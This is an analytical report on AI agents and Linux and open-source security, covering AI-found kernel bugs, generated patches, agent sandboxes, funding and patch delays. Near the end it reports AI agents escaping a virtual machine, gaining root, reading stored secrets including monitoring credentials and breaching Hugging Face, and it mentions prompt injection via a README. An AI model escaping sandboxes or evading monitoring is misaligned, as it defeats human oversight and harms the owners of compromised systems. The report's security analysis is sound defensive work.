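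A different objection is that attackers can work out what was wrong by comparing the code before and after a public fix. LinuxSecurity notes that this used to require scarce expertise, so defenders often had some time to test and install an update before anyone could exploit the bug. Agents can now do much of this analysis. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that they can turn even scattered public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. If so, leaving the exploit details out of a patch's description hides less than it once did.

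This problem is serious, and embargoes don't solve it. Kernel developers usually keep an issue private for at most 7 days, after which the fix becomes public and attackers can study it. Most users are unprotected during those days because they have no patch to install. Madhavapeddy concludes that projects need to release fixes faster. The period after publication, while distributions prepare their updates, is more dangerous. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, moved to a two-week update cycle in September partly for this reason, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026).

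Publishing a flaw without a fix is much worse than publishing the fix, because attackers can read about the problem before anyone has a remedy. In October, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports security flaws, apparently sent several unpatched kernel flaws to the public mailing list by mistake. Two of them had severity scores of 9.0 out of 10, according to Slashdot's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* (2026). The procedure for AI-found bugs is meant to avoid this by making the patch public. It works less well when a reporter has found a real bug but can't write the fix.

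The rule also depends on reporters being honest about how they found a bug. A researcher who wants an embargo, perhaps to time an announcement, can avoid mentioning that they used AI. To make honesty easier, the guide includes a promise that reporters who follow the public procedure "will never be blamed for it". The promise should reassure people who fear being accused of irresponsible disclosure, but it gives others no reason to admit that they used an agent.

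### Who is responsible for a generated patch

Patches create more work than reports in some parts of the kernel. Jakub Kicinski, who helps maintain the networking code, wrote, "We are completely overwhelmed." He handled 648 patches in the main networking queue for Linux 7.3, and estimated that AI was behind between a third and a half of them and that these were low-priority fixes, clean-ups and clarifications.

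Many of these patches may have been correct, but even a correct patch that rewords a comment or handles an error that never occurs takes time to review, and it joins the same queue as a fix for a serious flaw. Before agents, the effort of writing a patch discouraged people from sending trivial ones. Now a submitter can produce one in a few minutes that may take a reviewer an hour to check.

The kernel's rules for AI-assisted patches rely on an older requirement that every patch carry a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a named person certifies that they have the right to contribute the code. The kernel's guidelines for coding assistants forbid AI agents from adding this line. The submitter must review the generated code, make sure that its licence is compatible with the kernel's, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the patch. They should also add an "Assisted-by" line that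 names the tool and the model.

For the kernel, this settles who is responsible for an agent's work, a question that the new agent accounts in Windows leave open. The agent is not a contributor, so there is always a person to ask. However, a signature doesn't prove that the signer understood the code. If a reviewer asks why a patch takes a particular lock, the submitter may copy the answer from the model that wrote the patch.

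Disclosure of AI use is harder to enforce than responsibility for a patch. Brown (2026), in *Zack's Kernel News*, asks whether anyone can identify AI-generated patches if submitters don't disclose them, and whether that matters if people care about the quality of the code. Quality matters more in the end, but a reviewer has to review the patch to judge it. An honest "Assisted-by" line at least gives the reviewer reason to be suspicious of a confident explanation for a bug that might not exist.

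Developers have also proposed adding instructions for the agents themselves in Linux 7.5. This could reduce honest mistakes, since many submitters never read the rules but their agents might. The instructions have the same weakness as the written warnings that Pirch and colleagues found in other agents, which is that only the model applies them. Someone who wants to send a hundred trivial patches can tell the agent to ignore the instructions.

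Kernel developers' reactions to AI patches vary. One reviewer of the memory-management code stepped down over poor-quality ones. Torvalds has been more positive about the fixes. When he released Linux 7.0 in April 2026, he suspected that AI tools were behind the steady flow of small corrections and expected them to keep finding rare cases for some time.

The difference may come more from their jobs than from their opinions of AI. By the time a patch reaches Torvalds, a maintainer has usually reviewed it and rejected the bad ones. The reviewers see everything, including plausible patches for bugs that don't exist. Such patches are especially risky in memory management, because nearly every other part of the kernel depends on it and a subtle mistake can corrupt data far from the code that caused it. If experienced reviewers leave, useful fixes will also reach Torvalds more slowly.

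### Sashiko's reviews

Google engineers have tried to reduce maintainers' workload with Sashiko, an open-source system of agents that reviews patches posted to the kernel's mailing lists. In November, Gushchin and Brewer (2026) argued in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* that reviewing code has always limited the speed of large open-source projects more than writing it has, so coding agents alone don't speed up development. If each maintainer can review ten patches a day, doubling the number that arrive only makes the queue longer.

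Sashiko examines a patch in several passes. In the version Roman Gushchin announced in March 2026, separate passes looked for different kinds of mistakes, such as errors in locking, memory handling or security, and a later pass tried to remove false findings before the system wrote its review. Sashiko divides its work in a similar way to OpenAI's bug-finding run, but it examines a proposed change rather than the whole kernel.

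Gushchin tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent kernel bugs by having it review the patch that introduced each one. He could identify these patches because kernel fixes normally name the change they repair. Sashiko found just over half of the bugs. Human reviewers had missed all 1,000 before the patches were merged. Gushchin estimated from a limited manual check that fewer than a fifth of Sashiko's findings were false.

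The test includes only bugs that somebody later noticed and fixed, so it is weak evidence about mistakes that are still hidden. The estimate of false findings is much less reliable than the detection rate, though it matters just as much to maintainers. If Sashiko makes fifty comments on a week's patches and ten are wrong, someone has to explain why each of the ten is wrong or learn which comments to ignore. Models have improved since the spring, so both figures have probably improved too.

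Handling AI-found bugs in public gives Sashiko a larger role, because it can check the fixes that reporters post along with all the other patches. Some of the extra work that agents create therefore goes to other agents first.

One agent can now find a bug, another can write the patch, and Sashiko can review it before any maintainer reads it. As with the critic in Chrome, models with similar training may make similar mistakes. If the model that writes a patch is wrong about when the kernel may free a piece of memory, the model that reviews it might miss the error. Sashiko is more useful as a filter that sends bad patches back to their authors than as a reason to approve good ones, and a person still has to make the final decision.

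### Deleting code that few people use

Some reports concern code that hardly anyone runs. After people used language models to find bugs in one such driver, `vme_user`, Kroah-Hartman responded by removing it from the kernel. The driver gave programs access to VME, a system for connecting circuit boards that dates from the early 1980s and survives mainly in industrial and military equipment.

Removing a little-used driver can take less work than repairing it. A maintainer could accept a fix for each reported bug, but few people have the hardware to test whether the driver still works afterwards, and the next AI model would probably find more bugs. Deleting the driver ends the reports and leaves attackers with slightly less code to study. Kernel developers can rarely remove features because they promise not to break programs, but that promise matters little if nobody runs the programs that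 depend on the driver.

The risk of removing a driver is that somebody still uses it. Owners of old industrial machines tend not to follow kernel mailing lists, and they may discover the removal only when they upgrade years later. They can stay on an older kernel for a while or maintain the driver themselves, which could be expensive for a small company. Even so, a driver that nobody is willing to maintain is a liability to everyone whose kernel includes it.

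Maintainers can retire an old network card's driver, but that can't help Kicinski much. Nearly every Linux machine uses the core networking code, so someone will have to keep reviewing patches to it.

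## Who builds and maintains agent isolation in shared open-source projects

The kernel developers who review isolation code are short of time too, and a company that makes coding agents can avoid their review by keeping its sandbox in its own product. For example, if it wants its agent to ask the user before opening any file outside the project, its engineers can write a supervisor with seccomp, ship it in the next update and redesign it a month later if users complain. If they propose the feature for the kernel instead, they need agreement from reviewers outside the company, and every competitor can use the result for free.

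Companies share isolation code when they gain more from reduced upkeep, or from products they can sell on top of the code, than they lose by giving up their head start. That balance is different for a kernel feature, a cloud system and a small tool on a developer's laptop.

### The price of a place in the kernel

Anyone who wants to add a Linux Security Module for agents, as Lindsey does, must meet conditions that Moore (2023) set out in *ANN*, an announcement to the kernel's security mailing list. The module's developers must commit to supporting it for years, even if they change jobs or their company loses interest. The module must differ enough from existing ones to justify the work of reviewing it. It also needs a public test suite and a basic threat model that other security developers find reasonable.

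The condition on interfaces is probably the hardest for agent software to meet. Moore calls anything that users' programs can see a "forever API" and tells authors not to add one that they can't support for at least 20 years. A module that read agents' manifests in a format designed in 2026 would have to support that format until at least 2046, though few people would confidently predict how agents will describe their needs even in 2028.

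Modules don't necessarily stay in the kernel forever. In May 2025, Moore's *[RFC] LSM deprecation / removal policies* outlined a draft process for retiring a module, after which developers could delete it. Moore expected the steps to vary with each module's design and with who still used it, so a company couldn't count on the process to remove a design it regretted.

If the module needs a new checkpoint in the kernel, called a hook, the hook must be general enough for other modules to use, and at least one module in the main kernel must make real use of it. Code kept outside the kernel doesn't count, and neither does the BPF LSM, which lets administrators attach their own small programs to the hooks. A company therefore can't get a hook accepted and keep the module that uses it private.

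Meeting the written conditions doesn't guarantee acceptance, because they leave the final decision to the maintainers. In *A formal request for process clarifications*, Dr. Greg (2025) asked for clearer rules on behalf of a team that had submitted a module called TSEM three years earlier. Torvalds (2025) replied in the same thread that Linux already had too many security modules. He advised the team to use existing security models, or at least to work with the existing developers, and he declined to arbitrate. A new module for agents therefore has poor prospects. Extending Landlock, as Wang proposes, is more promising because Landlock already has a maintainer, tests and users.

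The shortage of reviewers is harder to fix than the rules. In January the TSEM developer asked how to structure a first submission of 10,000 to 15,000 lines, and complained that Microsoft wasn't giving Moore, its employee, the resources to provide such guidance. In *Improved guidance for LSM submissions*, Moore (2026) answered that he was limited by how long he could work on difficult problems before he burned out for the day. He ranks tasks partly by how many people will benefit, and a guide for authors of new modules didn't rank high enough. Casey Schaufler, another developer of security modules, wrote of the reviewers in the same thread, "Many are overworked, some are hobbyists".

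Microsoft could pay for a second reviewer, but other developers would need time to trust that person's judgement. They have good reason to be careful, since the attacker who planted the XZ backdoor spent more than two years earning a maintainer's trust, as Salaün recounts. One of the malicious changes disabled XZ's support for Landlock.

### What sharing saves

Salaün gives three practical reasons to put code in the main kernel: it reaches every user, other people's reviews improve it, and it is easier to maintain. Maintenance is easier because kernel developers who change an internal function normally update all the code in the main kernel that calls it.

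Landlock has also gained features and fixes from people other than its maintainer, all work that a company with its own private sandbox would have had to pay for. According to Landlock's fifth newsletter, Tahera Fahimi, who worked on the project as an intern, added limits on the signals that a sandboxed program can send to other programs. Mikhail Ivanov fixed a bug that made the TCP rules block other protocols. Ryan Sullivan and reviewers at Red Hat turned Landlock on by default in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.6 and copied newer features into its older kernel.

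Even after Landlock was accepted into the kernel, it wasn't enabled by default everywhere. Linux distributions often replace the kernel's standard list of active modules with their own, so Landlock's developers had to ask them to add it. Container tools' seccomp filters also blocked Landlock's new system calls until each tool's maintainers agreed to allow them.

### Landlock, Agent Sandbox and Sandlock

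Salaün began Landlock in 2016 as an extension of seccomp, but found that the point where system calls enter the kernel was the wrong place to check what a request means. The second version moved to the LSM framework and let users write their rules as eBPF programs. He dropped eBPF in 2020 because attackers could use it against the kernel. Linux 5.13, released in 2021, included the 34th version of the patches.

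The review took five years, longer than most companies would wait for a feature, but it produced a better design. A Landlock built on eBPF would have exposed more of the kernel to the programs it was meant to confine. Salaün also kept the first version small so that it would take less work to review. Nearly three years later, in Linux 6.7, Landlock still had only about 2,000 lines of code, plus 5,400 lines of tests. The submission the TSEM developer described was at least five times as large.

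Landlock owes a good deal to Microsoft. Salaün worked there when he described the project in 2024, Moore still worked there in January 2026, and Wang is an engineer there but works on Landlock in their spare time. If Microsoft lost interest, the work might slow, but it probably wouldn't stop. Moore writes that companies employ most maintainers of large kernel subsystems at least partly for that work. He has maintained at least one subsystem for more than 18 years while working for several companies, and has left jobs that conflicted with it.

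Google moved faster with Agent Sandbox, which went from a first version to a supported part of Google's paid Kubernetes service in about six months. The project belongs to SIG Apps, according to Cloud Native Now's *Kubernetes Builds a Sandbox CRD for AI Agents*, so Google's competitors can use and change it. But it is not fully independent of Google, because Kuo, who leads SIG Apps, works there.

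Google has good commercial reasons to share Agent Sandbox. Customers are more willing to build on an interface they could take to another cloud, and every company that adopts it is a possible customer for Google's faster managed version. Google keeps some features for that version, such as restoring idle agents from snapshots. Other companies help build the isolation underneath. Google develops gVisor, while engineers at Ant Group and NVIDIA work on Kata Containers. Northflank, a hosting company that already used both runtimes, described Agent Sandbox as filling a gap in Kubernetes, according to Cloud Native Now.

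Wang and Zheng, of the company Multikernel Technologies and the University of California, Santa Cruz, wrote Sandlock in about 7,000 lines of Rust. They argue that Linux already has enough isolation mechanisms. Sandlock runs on an ordinary kernel and stays outside it, so they didn't need anyone's permission to build it and can redesign its interface whenever they like. That freedom is useful because nobody in the field yet knows what a good policy looks like.

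But this approach leaves more for the tool's own developers to get right. A supervisor has to track what the kernel is doing, and Salaün warns that any mismatch can become a vulnerability. Wang and Zheng have to update theirs as Linux adds system calls. Landlock's rules need much less upkeep because they refer to files and ports, and because other kernel developers maintain the LSM checkpoints.

Sandlock's handling of UDP shows how the two routes can help each other. Landlock couldn't control UDP when Wang and Zheng built Sandlock, so they sent those connections through Sandlock's supervisor. Linux 7.2 has since added UDP rules to Landlock, and Sandlock could now let the kernel handle the simplest cases. A tool outside the kernel can try out a feature for a year or two, and its users then provide the evidence of demand that kernel reviewers ask for. That seems better for most agent features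 than proposing them to the kernel first.

### Ten sandboxes and counting

There are certainly more than ten sandboxes for AI agents. OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Zed each have one. Microsoft has MXC, Docker has microVM sandboxes, and Kubernetes has Agent Sandbox. Smaller teams have published Sandlock, Landstrip and nono.

These isolation tools appeared around the same time partly because they had become easy to build. With Landlock, seccomp and bubblewrap, a small team can have one working in weeks. Vendors of coding agents also have to support macOS and Windows, where a new Linux feature doesn't help, so they need their own isolation layer anyway.

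Some developers also found that existing tools lacked features they wanted. Wang and Zheng compared Sandlock with Docker, gVisor, Firejail, bubblewrap and Firecracker, which runs microVMs. They reported that none of the other five could filter web requests by method and path, or let the program running an agent tighten the rules while a command was in progress. Walters would probably reply that a container and a web proxy cover most of this. That seems fair for filtering requests, but changing the rules during a command is harder to build by combining existing tools.

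The duplication makes more work for users and leaves gaps. A developer who uses both Cursor and Claude Code has to learn two sets of defaults and block access to the SSH key twice, in two different formats. Anyone who blocks it in only one tool is still exposed. Each sandbox also needs its own security review, and there are too few qualified people to review ten of them properly. The flaws that Walters found in two new sandboxes suggest that nobody had examined them closely before.

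Having several different sandboxes has some value, since a mistake in one sandbox's policy doesn't affect the users of another. It helps less against flaws in the kernel features that most of the Linux tools share.

A shared policy format would remove some of the duplication without requiring everyone to use the same sandbox. If several agents accepted the same format, a developer could write the rule about the SSH key once. In its newsletter, the Landlock project described work on a configuration format and a tool to make it easy to use. It also asked for help and suggested that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, might host guidelines for developers on sandboxing their programs.

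### Where the grants go

AI companies have given open-source security a good deal of money and computing since the start of 2026, most of it for dealing with bugs:

| Programme | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Linux Foundation grants, March 2026 | $12.5 million | Sorting and fixing reported bugs |
| Project Glasswing, spring 2026 | Up to $100 million in Claude credits and $4 million in donations | Finding and fixing bugs |
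| Patch the Planet, June 2026 | No total given; engineers' time, ChatGPT Pro and API credits | Finding, checking and fixing bugs |
| Defender Advantage Fund, August 2026 | $35 million in Claude credits | Fixing bugs, automating that work, and safer designs |

The March grants came from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). AWS gave $2.5 million of the total. OpenSSF manages the money with Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund that had previously made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million. According to AWS, those earlier grants have paid for full-time security engineers, audits and better release tools.

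Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to a model good at finding flaws. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* lists the donations as $2.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation, which looks after several hundred open-source projects. The project also provided credits, but these were for the whole effort, whose members include Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so open-source projects probably received only part of them.

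Adding these announcements together would count some of the money more than once. For example, the Apache Software Foundation started an AI initiative with $1.5 million from Anthropic, apparently the same gift, and $250,000 from Alpha-Omega, which AI companies also fund.

A project can use credits to sort reports or draft patches, but it can't pay maintainers with them. Credits also cost the company that gives them less than their face value. OpenAI's October search of the kernel alone used $1.2 million worth of its model. At that rate, the March grants would have paid for about ten such searches, and reviewing the results would probably cost far more than the searches themselves.

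Some programmes do pay for people to help maintainers. Since May 2026 Alpha-Omega has funded security engineers who work inside open-source communities, including Linux and FreeBSD. They check reports before maintainers see them and help write the fixes (Alpha-Omega, *SEIRs*). In Patch the Planet, each selected project gets a Trail of Bits engineer for a week. The first week produced 64 proposed code changes and 51 issue reports across 19 projects (Trail of Bits, *Introducing Patch the Planet*, 2026). GitHub and Microsoft ran a smaller pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, 2026).

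None of these programmes lists isolation as a purpose. The closest is one of the Defender Advantage Fund's three aims, which TNW (2026) describes as designs that close whole classes of attack. A better sandbox would qualify, but so would rewriting an old program in Rust. Fixing kernel bugs makes existing sandboxes safer but doesn't free anyone to review Wang's Landlock patches.

The companies pay for isolation mainly through salaries, such as Moore's and Kuo's. These salaries don't appear in any press release, so the grants alone are less than what companies spend on shared protection, by an amount that nobody outside the companies can determine.

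### Whether it relieves maintainers

Greg Kroah-Hartman said of the March grants that "Grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem" AI tools were causing for security teams. He then praised OpenSSF for having the staff and resources to help overworked maintainers. Because both comments come from the Linux Foundation's own announcement, his doubt is more informative than his praise.

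The load was still growing in late summer. In *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, Poireault (2026) reports that OpenSSL, which provides encryption for much of the internet, said its security inbox had gone from about nine messages a month to about 70. OpenSSF's Christopher Robinson added that many reports now describe real flaws. Maintainers waste less time on these reports but can't dismiss them.

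Outside help can also look like a takeover. In June the Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites, a shared team that coordinates fixes for critical projects. Its members, which include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI according to SecurityWeek, provide engineers and money. Eli Schwartz, a Gentoo Linux developer, had heard that Akrites would declare itself "maintainer of last resort" for any project that fixed its bugs too slowly. Wheeler (2026), in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, responded by pointing to the official announcement, which includes a promise to send fixes back to the original projects. The promise is sensible, but it doesn't settle what happens when a volunteer maintainer rejects a fix that a user of the software, such as a bank, is waiting for.

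### Who has a reason to pay

Companies profiting from agents arguably pay too little for shared protection. *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* (Ferreira, 2026) covers a report that nearly half of critical open-source software relies on one or two poorly paid maintainers. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a warning from authors at the ACM, a society of computer scientists, that coding tools create review work for projects without reliable funding. Both articles concern open source in general. The best evidence specific to agent isolation is Wang's supervisor, which one person has been developing in spare time since March 2025, although it would be useful to every coding agent on Linux.

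The opposing argument is that these companies have enough at stake to pay without being asked. A cloud provider whose customer's agent breaks into another customer's data could lose both customers, so Google has a strong reason to fund gVisor and Agent Sandbox. Customers will also pay for such protection. According to Poireault, IBM and Red Hat announced Lightwell, a $5 billion project to fix the open-source software that Red Hat's business customers run. Although that is a headline figure for a much broader programme, it is 400 times the March grants, a large enough difference to matter.

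Self-interest therefore gives companies a strong reason to build shared isolation where they sell it, as in Kubernetes, but a weaker one on a developer's own computer. If a coding agent leaks an SSH key there, the developer or their employer bears most of the loss, and the agent's vendor may never hear about it. A widely reported theft would hurt sales, so the vendor still has some reason to act, but a sandbox in its own product addresses that risk faster than a kernel feature would and doesn't help rivals.

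More money could give the people already doing the work more time for it, though it wouldn't settle the remaining design questions in Wang's proposal or persuade Torvalds that Linux needs another security module. Microsoft sells a coding agent and employs Wang, so it could start by letting Wang work on the supervisor during office hours.

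## Whether protection reaches users as fast as agents do

Protection can lag behind agents in availability, adoption and effectiveness. Even if Wang finished the Landlock supervisor tomorrow and the kernel's maintainers accepted it at once, most Linux users would probably wait a year or more for it. Their distributions would have to ship a kernel that includes it, and the makers of coding agents would have to write code that uses it. Some users would then leave the sandbox off, and an attacker might still break through it when it was on.

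### From first announcement to default use

Landlock, Windows agent accounts, Agent Sandbox and Chrome's origin sets reached users at very different speeds:

| Mechanism | First announced | First release | Wider release | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlock | 2016 | June 2021, in Linux 5.13 | November 2021 in Fedora 35; May 2025 in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.6 | In most large distributions, but only for programs that request it |
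| Windows agent accounts | October 2025 | November 2025, in test builds | Still in preview in June 2026 | No |
| Agent Sandbox | November 2025 | November 2025, as a preview | May 2026, on GKE | No |
| Chrome's origin sets | December 2025 | January 2026, with one of the two sets | Mid-2026, as auto browse reached more products | Yes, as part of auto browse |

According to Corbet's *Landlock (finally) sets sail* (2021), hardly anyone objected to Landlock's purpose, but its design took years to settle. Reviewers had recommended dedicated system calls for some time before Salaün tried them in 2020.

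Salaün then had to persuade the distributions. Almost all of them build their own kernel with their own settings, as Salaün explains, so a program can't assume that its user's kernel has every feature of the main one. The change can be as small as the one word Salaün asked Ubuntu's kernel developers to add to a setting. They agreed, partly because the main kernel already had it.

Red Hat took nearly four years to turn Landlock on, and even then its kernel lacked the newest features. According to the Landlock newsletter, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.6 supports Landlock up to version 5, while Linux 6.15 already had version 7. Salaün's documentation now describes version 12, which adds rules for namespaces. Sandlock needs version 6, so it would not run on Red Hat's 9.6 kernel as first released. Red Hat can't sensibly add only the UDP rules from version 10, because programs check a single version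 number to determine which features Landlock supports. In the comments under Corbet's article, Salaün warned distributions against adding features selectively.

After that, other software has to adopt the feature. Landlock's *Integrations* lists several agent sandboxes that use Landlock. But it lists the changes to runc (which starts containers for Docker and Kubernetes) and systemd (which manages services on most Linux machines) as proposed but not yet accepted.

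Google released part of Chrome's origin sets within two months of describing them because it writes the agent, the browser and the update system. Google's *The new era of browsing* announced auto browse for macOS, Windows and Chromebook Plus together. Everyone who got the agent also got this protection, and none of those platforms needed a new kernel feature first.

The agent's access has grown quickly too. Since July 30, users have been able to let Gemini Spark, Google's background agent, use their logged-in accounts through Chrome (Coimbra and Dsilva, 2026, *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome*). PPC Land reports that Google left out the European Economic Area and Switzerland. In August, *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android* (Dsilva, 2026) announced auto browse for paying Android users in the United States.

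Managed clouds can move quickly for a similar reason. Google runs the machines under GKE, so it can offer Agent Sandbox there without waiting for customers to upgrade their kernels. But customers still have to request a sandbox; otherwise, Kubernetes runs their agents in ordinary pods.

Microsoft controls Windows updates, so it could probably turn on agent accounts for everyone within a month or two. It has kept them off while it adds controls, such as the administrator policies it put into public preview in late 2025. Caution makes sense for a feature that can open a user's documents to an agent, but in the meantime the feature doesn't protect people who run other agents on Windows. Microsoft moved faster with MXC, which went from early preview to general availability between June and October 2026. In June, microVMs were still on its roadmap, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2026).

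Agents have spread faster than most of these protections. By Microsoft's count, Agent 365 gained more than 50 million agents in its first six months. In May, InfoQ (2026) cited a count by the data company Databricks showing 327% growth in multi-agent workflows in recent months. It also cited a figure from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Kubernetes, showing that 66% of organisations use Kubernetes for generative AI. Microsoft, Databricks and the foundation all benefit from the growth they report. A registered agent may also do very little, and the 66% includes AI systems that aren't agents. Protection is growing too, at least on GKE, where Royal and Hockin report that the number of sandboxes rose more than sixteenfold in under five months.

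The comparison is also a little unfair to Linux, because Fedora, Debian and Ubuntu had enabled Landlock before coding agents became popular, and containers are older still. The newer features are the ones arriving late, such as controlling UDP and approving a program's request while it waits.

### Who runs a sandbox

Many developers use none of this. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, ran an informal online survey before building a sandbox for coding agents on macOS. Of the 80 people who answered, 68 used coding agents, and he asked them whether they had used an isolation environment for those agents:

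| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Use one now | 26 | 38.2% |
| Used one but stopped | 7 | 10.3% |
| Never used one | 35 | 51.5% |

By this count, 42 of the 68, or 62%, ran their agents without a sandbox. But 7 of those who had never used one said the sandbox built into their agent was enough. If they do have one, the number without any falls to 35, just over half. It could be lower still, because Codex and Cursor turn their sandboxes on by default and some respondents may not have counted those as isolation environments. Even so, default sandboxes often let commands read the whole disk, which would leave many of these users' SSH keys exposed.

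The 35 who had never used a sandbox could choose several reasons:

| Reason | People |
|---|---:|
| Never considered it | 21 |
| Not aware of any good options | 11 |
| Security benefit not worth the effort | 9 |
| The agent's built-in sandbox is sufficient | 7 |
| Looked into it, but it seemed too difficult | 4 |

Of the seven people who had stopped using a sandbox, six said the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Among the 33 current and former users, the most common complaints were having to set up tools and logins from scratch (8 people), getting network ports to work (8) and sharing files with the sandbox (7). Nine of the 26 current users had no significant difficulties.

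Prasakis designed SideKernel to address those complaints. The user types one command in a project folder, and SideKernel starts a microVM with Claude Code installed and access to that folder. The agent can request files from elsewhere, and the user approves the requests from outside the sandbox. When a program in the sandbox opens a network port, SideKernel automatically makes it reachable from the Mac. The user can save installed packages for the next session. A small proxy on the Mac adds the login to the agent's requests, so the login does not have to stay in the sandbox.

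In the README example, the SSH key would be safe unless the user approved a request for it. The planted sentence could still make the agent damage the project or upload its source code, because the agent has full access to the project folder and the network is open unless the user blocks it. Prasakis accepts some of these risks for convenience. For example, he notes that a malicious agent could use the automatic port feature to offer a harmful service to the host.

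SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19 of 23 tests for convenience features, while three other microVM tools passed 12. Prasakis wrote both the tests and SideKernel, so this is weak evidence that people would find SideKernel easier. Nobody has done a formal security review of it or shown that it persuades more people to use a sandbox. The survey gives some reason to doubt that it would. Only 4 of the 35 respondents who had never used a sandbox found the idea too difficult, whereas 21 had never thought about it, and a better tool doesn't help people who aren't looking for one. A sandbox that the agent's vendor turns on by default would reach them.

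The percentages are a poor guide to developers in general. Prasakis recruited through his professional network, a startup community in Zurich and Georgia Tech's online groups. A third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity, so he expects real sandbox use to be well below 38%. That seems likely for sandboxes people install themselves, but the survey can't show how many rely on default ones. Even a random sample of 68 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

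### How well the isolation holds

In August 2026, Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* reported that an OpenAI model for cybersecurity work escaped a standard virtual machine but not Firecracker. The month before, OpenAI's agents had used a known kernel flaw to gain root access to a machine inside the company's systems, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

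Both cases differ considerably from a developer asking a coding agent to run tests. Trail of Bits had told its model to escape, and OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking skills without the usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's production software and instructions could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. An ordinary developer is still much more likely to lose a key because the agent had permission to read it than because the agent escaped. But a company that runs agents for strangers, or lets agents do security research, needs to plan for an escape.

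Both organisations draw mostly familiar lessons, of which updating quickly is probably the most urgent. Trail of Bits ran its test on Debian 12, an older version of a distribution known for stability, and found that some existing fixes had not reached it. In one case, nobody had recognised the bug as a security problem. Trail of Bits now considers a distribution with rapid updates a requirement for this kind of work. But updates can also break software, which is why people choose older distributions.

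Removing whatever the task doesn't need from a virtual machine, even the display, also helps because it reduces the attack surface (the code that an attacker can reach). Firecracker's designers left most such features out from the beginning. Trail of Bits doesn't rule out that the model would have escaped from Firecracker with more time. A single test can't show how much stronger Firecracker is, but the test is still good evidence for choosing a microVM over a general-purpose virtual machine. After its own incident, OpenAI required microVMs for all workloads in the research environment concerned.

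Limiting credentials reduces the damage when isolation fails. OpenAI's agents could read 956 stored secrets during the July incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A sandbox for running tests rarely needs more than one or two secrets, and an agent that escapes gains much less if those secrets expire within hours.

Trail of Bits also recommends limiting how long an agent can run and giving each task a fresh environment. OpenAI's models were more likely to probe their sandbox the longer they worked on a task, which supports the time limit. A fresh environment would remove a planted program that could otherwise survive on an Agent Sandbox disk or in a system saved with SideKernel.

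Logging can't prevent an escape, but it can help staff stop one sooner. OpenAI discovered the July activity through an alert about unusual use of internal accounts. The 956 secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that raised the alert, which is a good reason to keep such tools out of agents' reach. OpenAI has since added sensors on host machines and is building a way to stop evaluations quickly across the company. It also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. However, OpenAI made that estimate already knowing what to look for.

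OpenAI concludes more broadly that no single control is reliable. It now places two independent layers of network restrictions around risky code, so that a mistake in one doesn't open the whole network. For a developer, the equivalent might be a sandbox with limited network access and no valuable credentials inside.

### From public fix to restarted machine

A kernel fix reaches a Linux user after the kernel's developers publish it, the distribution prepares and tests an update, and the user's machine restarts. The restart is necessary because installing a new kernel doesn't replace the one already running. Some distributions offer live patching, which can apply some fixes without a restart.

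A public fix also helps attackers, because agents can now do much of the work of finding the flaw behind it. In *Patch-to-PoC* (February 2026), researchers gave an AI agent only a kernel fix and had it try to reproduce the flaw. It succeeded in more than half of 100 cases, according to LinuxSecurity's *How AI Is Shrinking Linux's Security Patch Window*. Reproducing a flaw is easier than building a reliable attack, but by October OpenAI's agents were producing hundreds of working kernel exploits.

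Suppose developers publish a fix at 9 a.m. on March 1. The distribution releases its update at the same hour on March 8, and the company that owns the machine restarts it at 9 a.m. on March 29, during monthly maintenance. If an attacker needs three weeks to turn the fix into an attack, the machine is exposed for the last seven days. If an AI agent does it in six hours, the machine is exposed for almost the whole month:

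| Time to build an attack | Distribution's update | Restart | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 3 weeks | March 8 | March 29 | 7 days |
| 6 hours | March 8 | March 29 | 27 days 18 hours |
| 6 hours | March 2 | March 29 | 27 days 18 hours |
| 6 hours | March 8 | March 9 | 7 days 18 hours |
| 6 hours | March 2 | March 3 | 1 day 18 hours |

In this example, waiting for the restart accounts for 21 of the nearly 28 days. Releasing the distribution's update six days earlier would not protect the machine any sooner, because the company would still restart it on March 29. Restarting the day after the update would remove 20 days of exposure. A faster release would make much difference only if the company restarted the machine that promptly.

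A new sandbox for every task doesn't shorten this delay. A fresh container still uses the host's old kernel. A fresh microVM can start with its own new kernel, but the host still needs a restart.

Distributions can also be the slowest step in getting a fix to users. *The Shrinking Security Margin*, a newsletter article, describes a serious kernel flaw that developers fixed on May 21, 2026. When a security company published attack code five weeks later, on June 25, many distributions had not yet released the fix, so their users could not have protected themselves by restarting their machines.

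After attack code for a different kernel flaw became public in April, people on a security mailing list complained about how kernel developers had handled the flaw. Kroah-Hartman answered that the security team receives reports of similar flaws all the time, and that this one clearly stood out only when the person who had reported it published the attack. In another message, he suggested that the distributions in difficulty were the ones that don't follow the stable kernel releases. A distribution that takes every stable release gets the fix without having to recognise it as urgent, but it also has to test many more changes.

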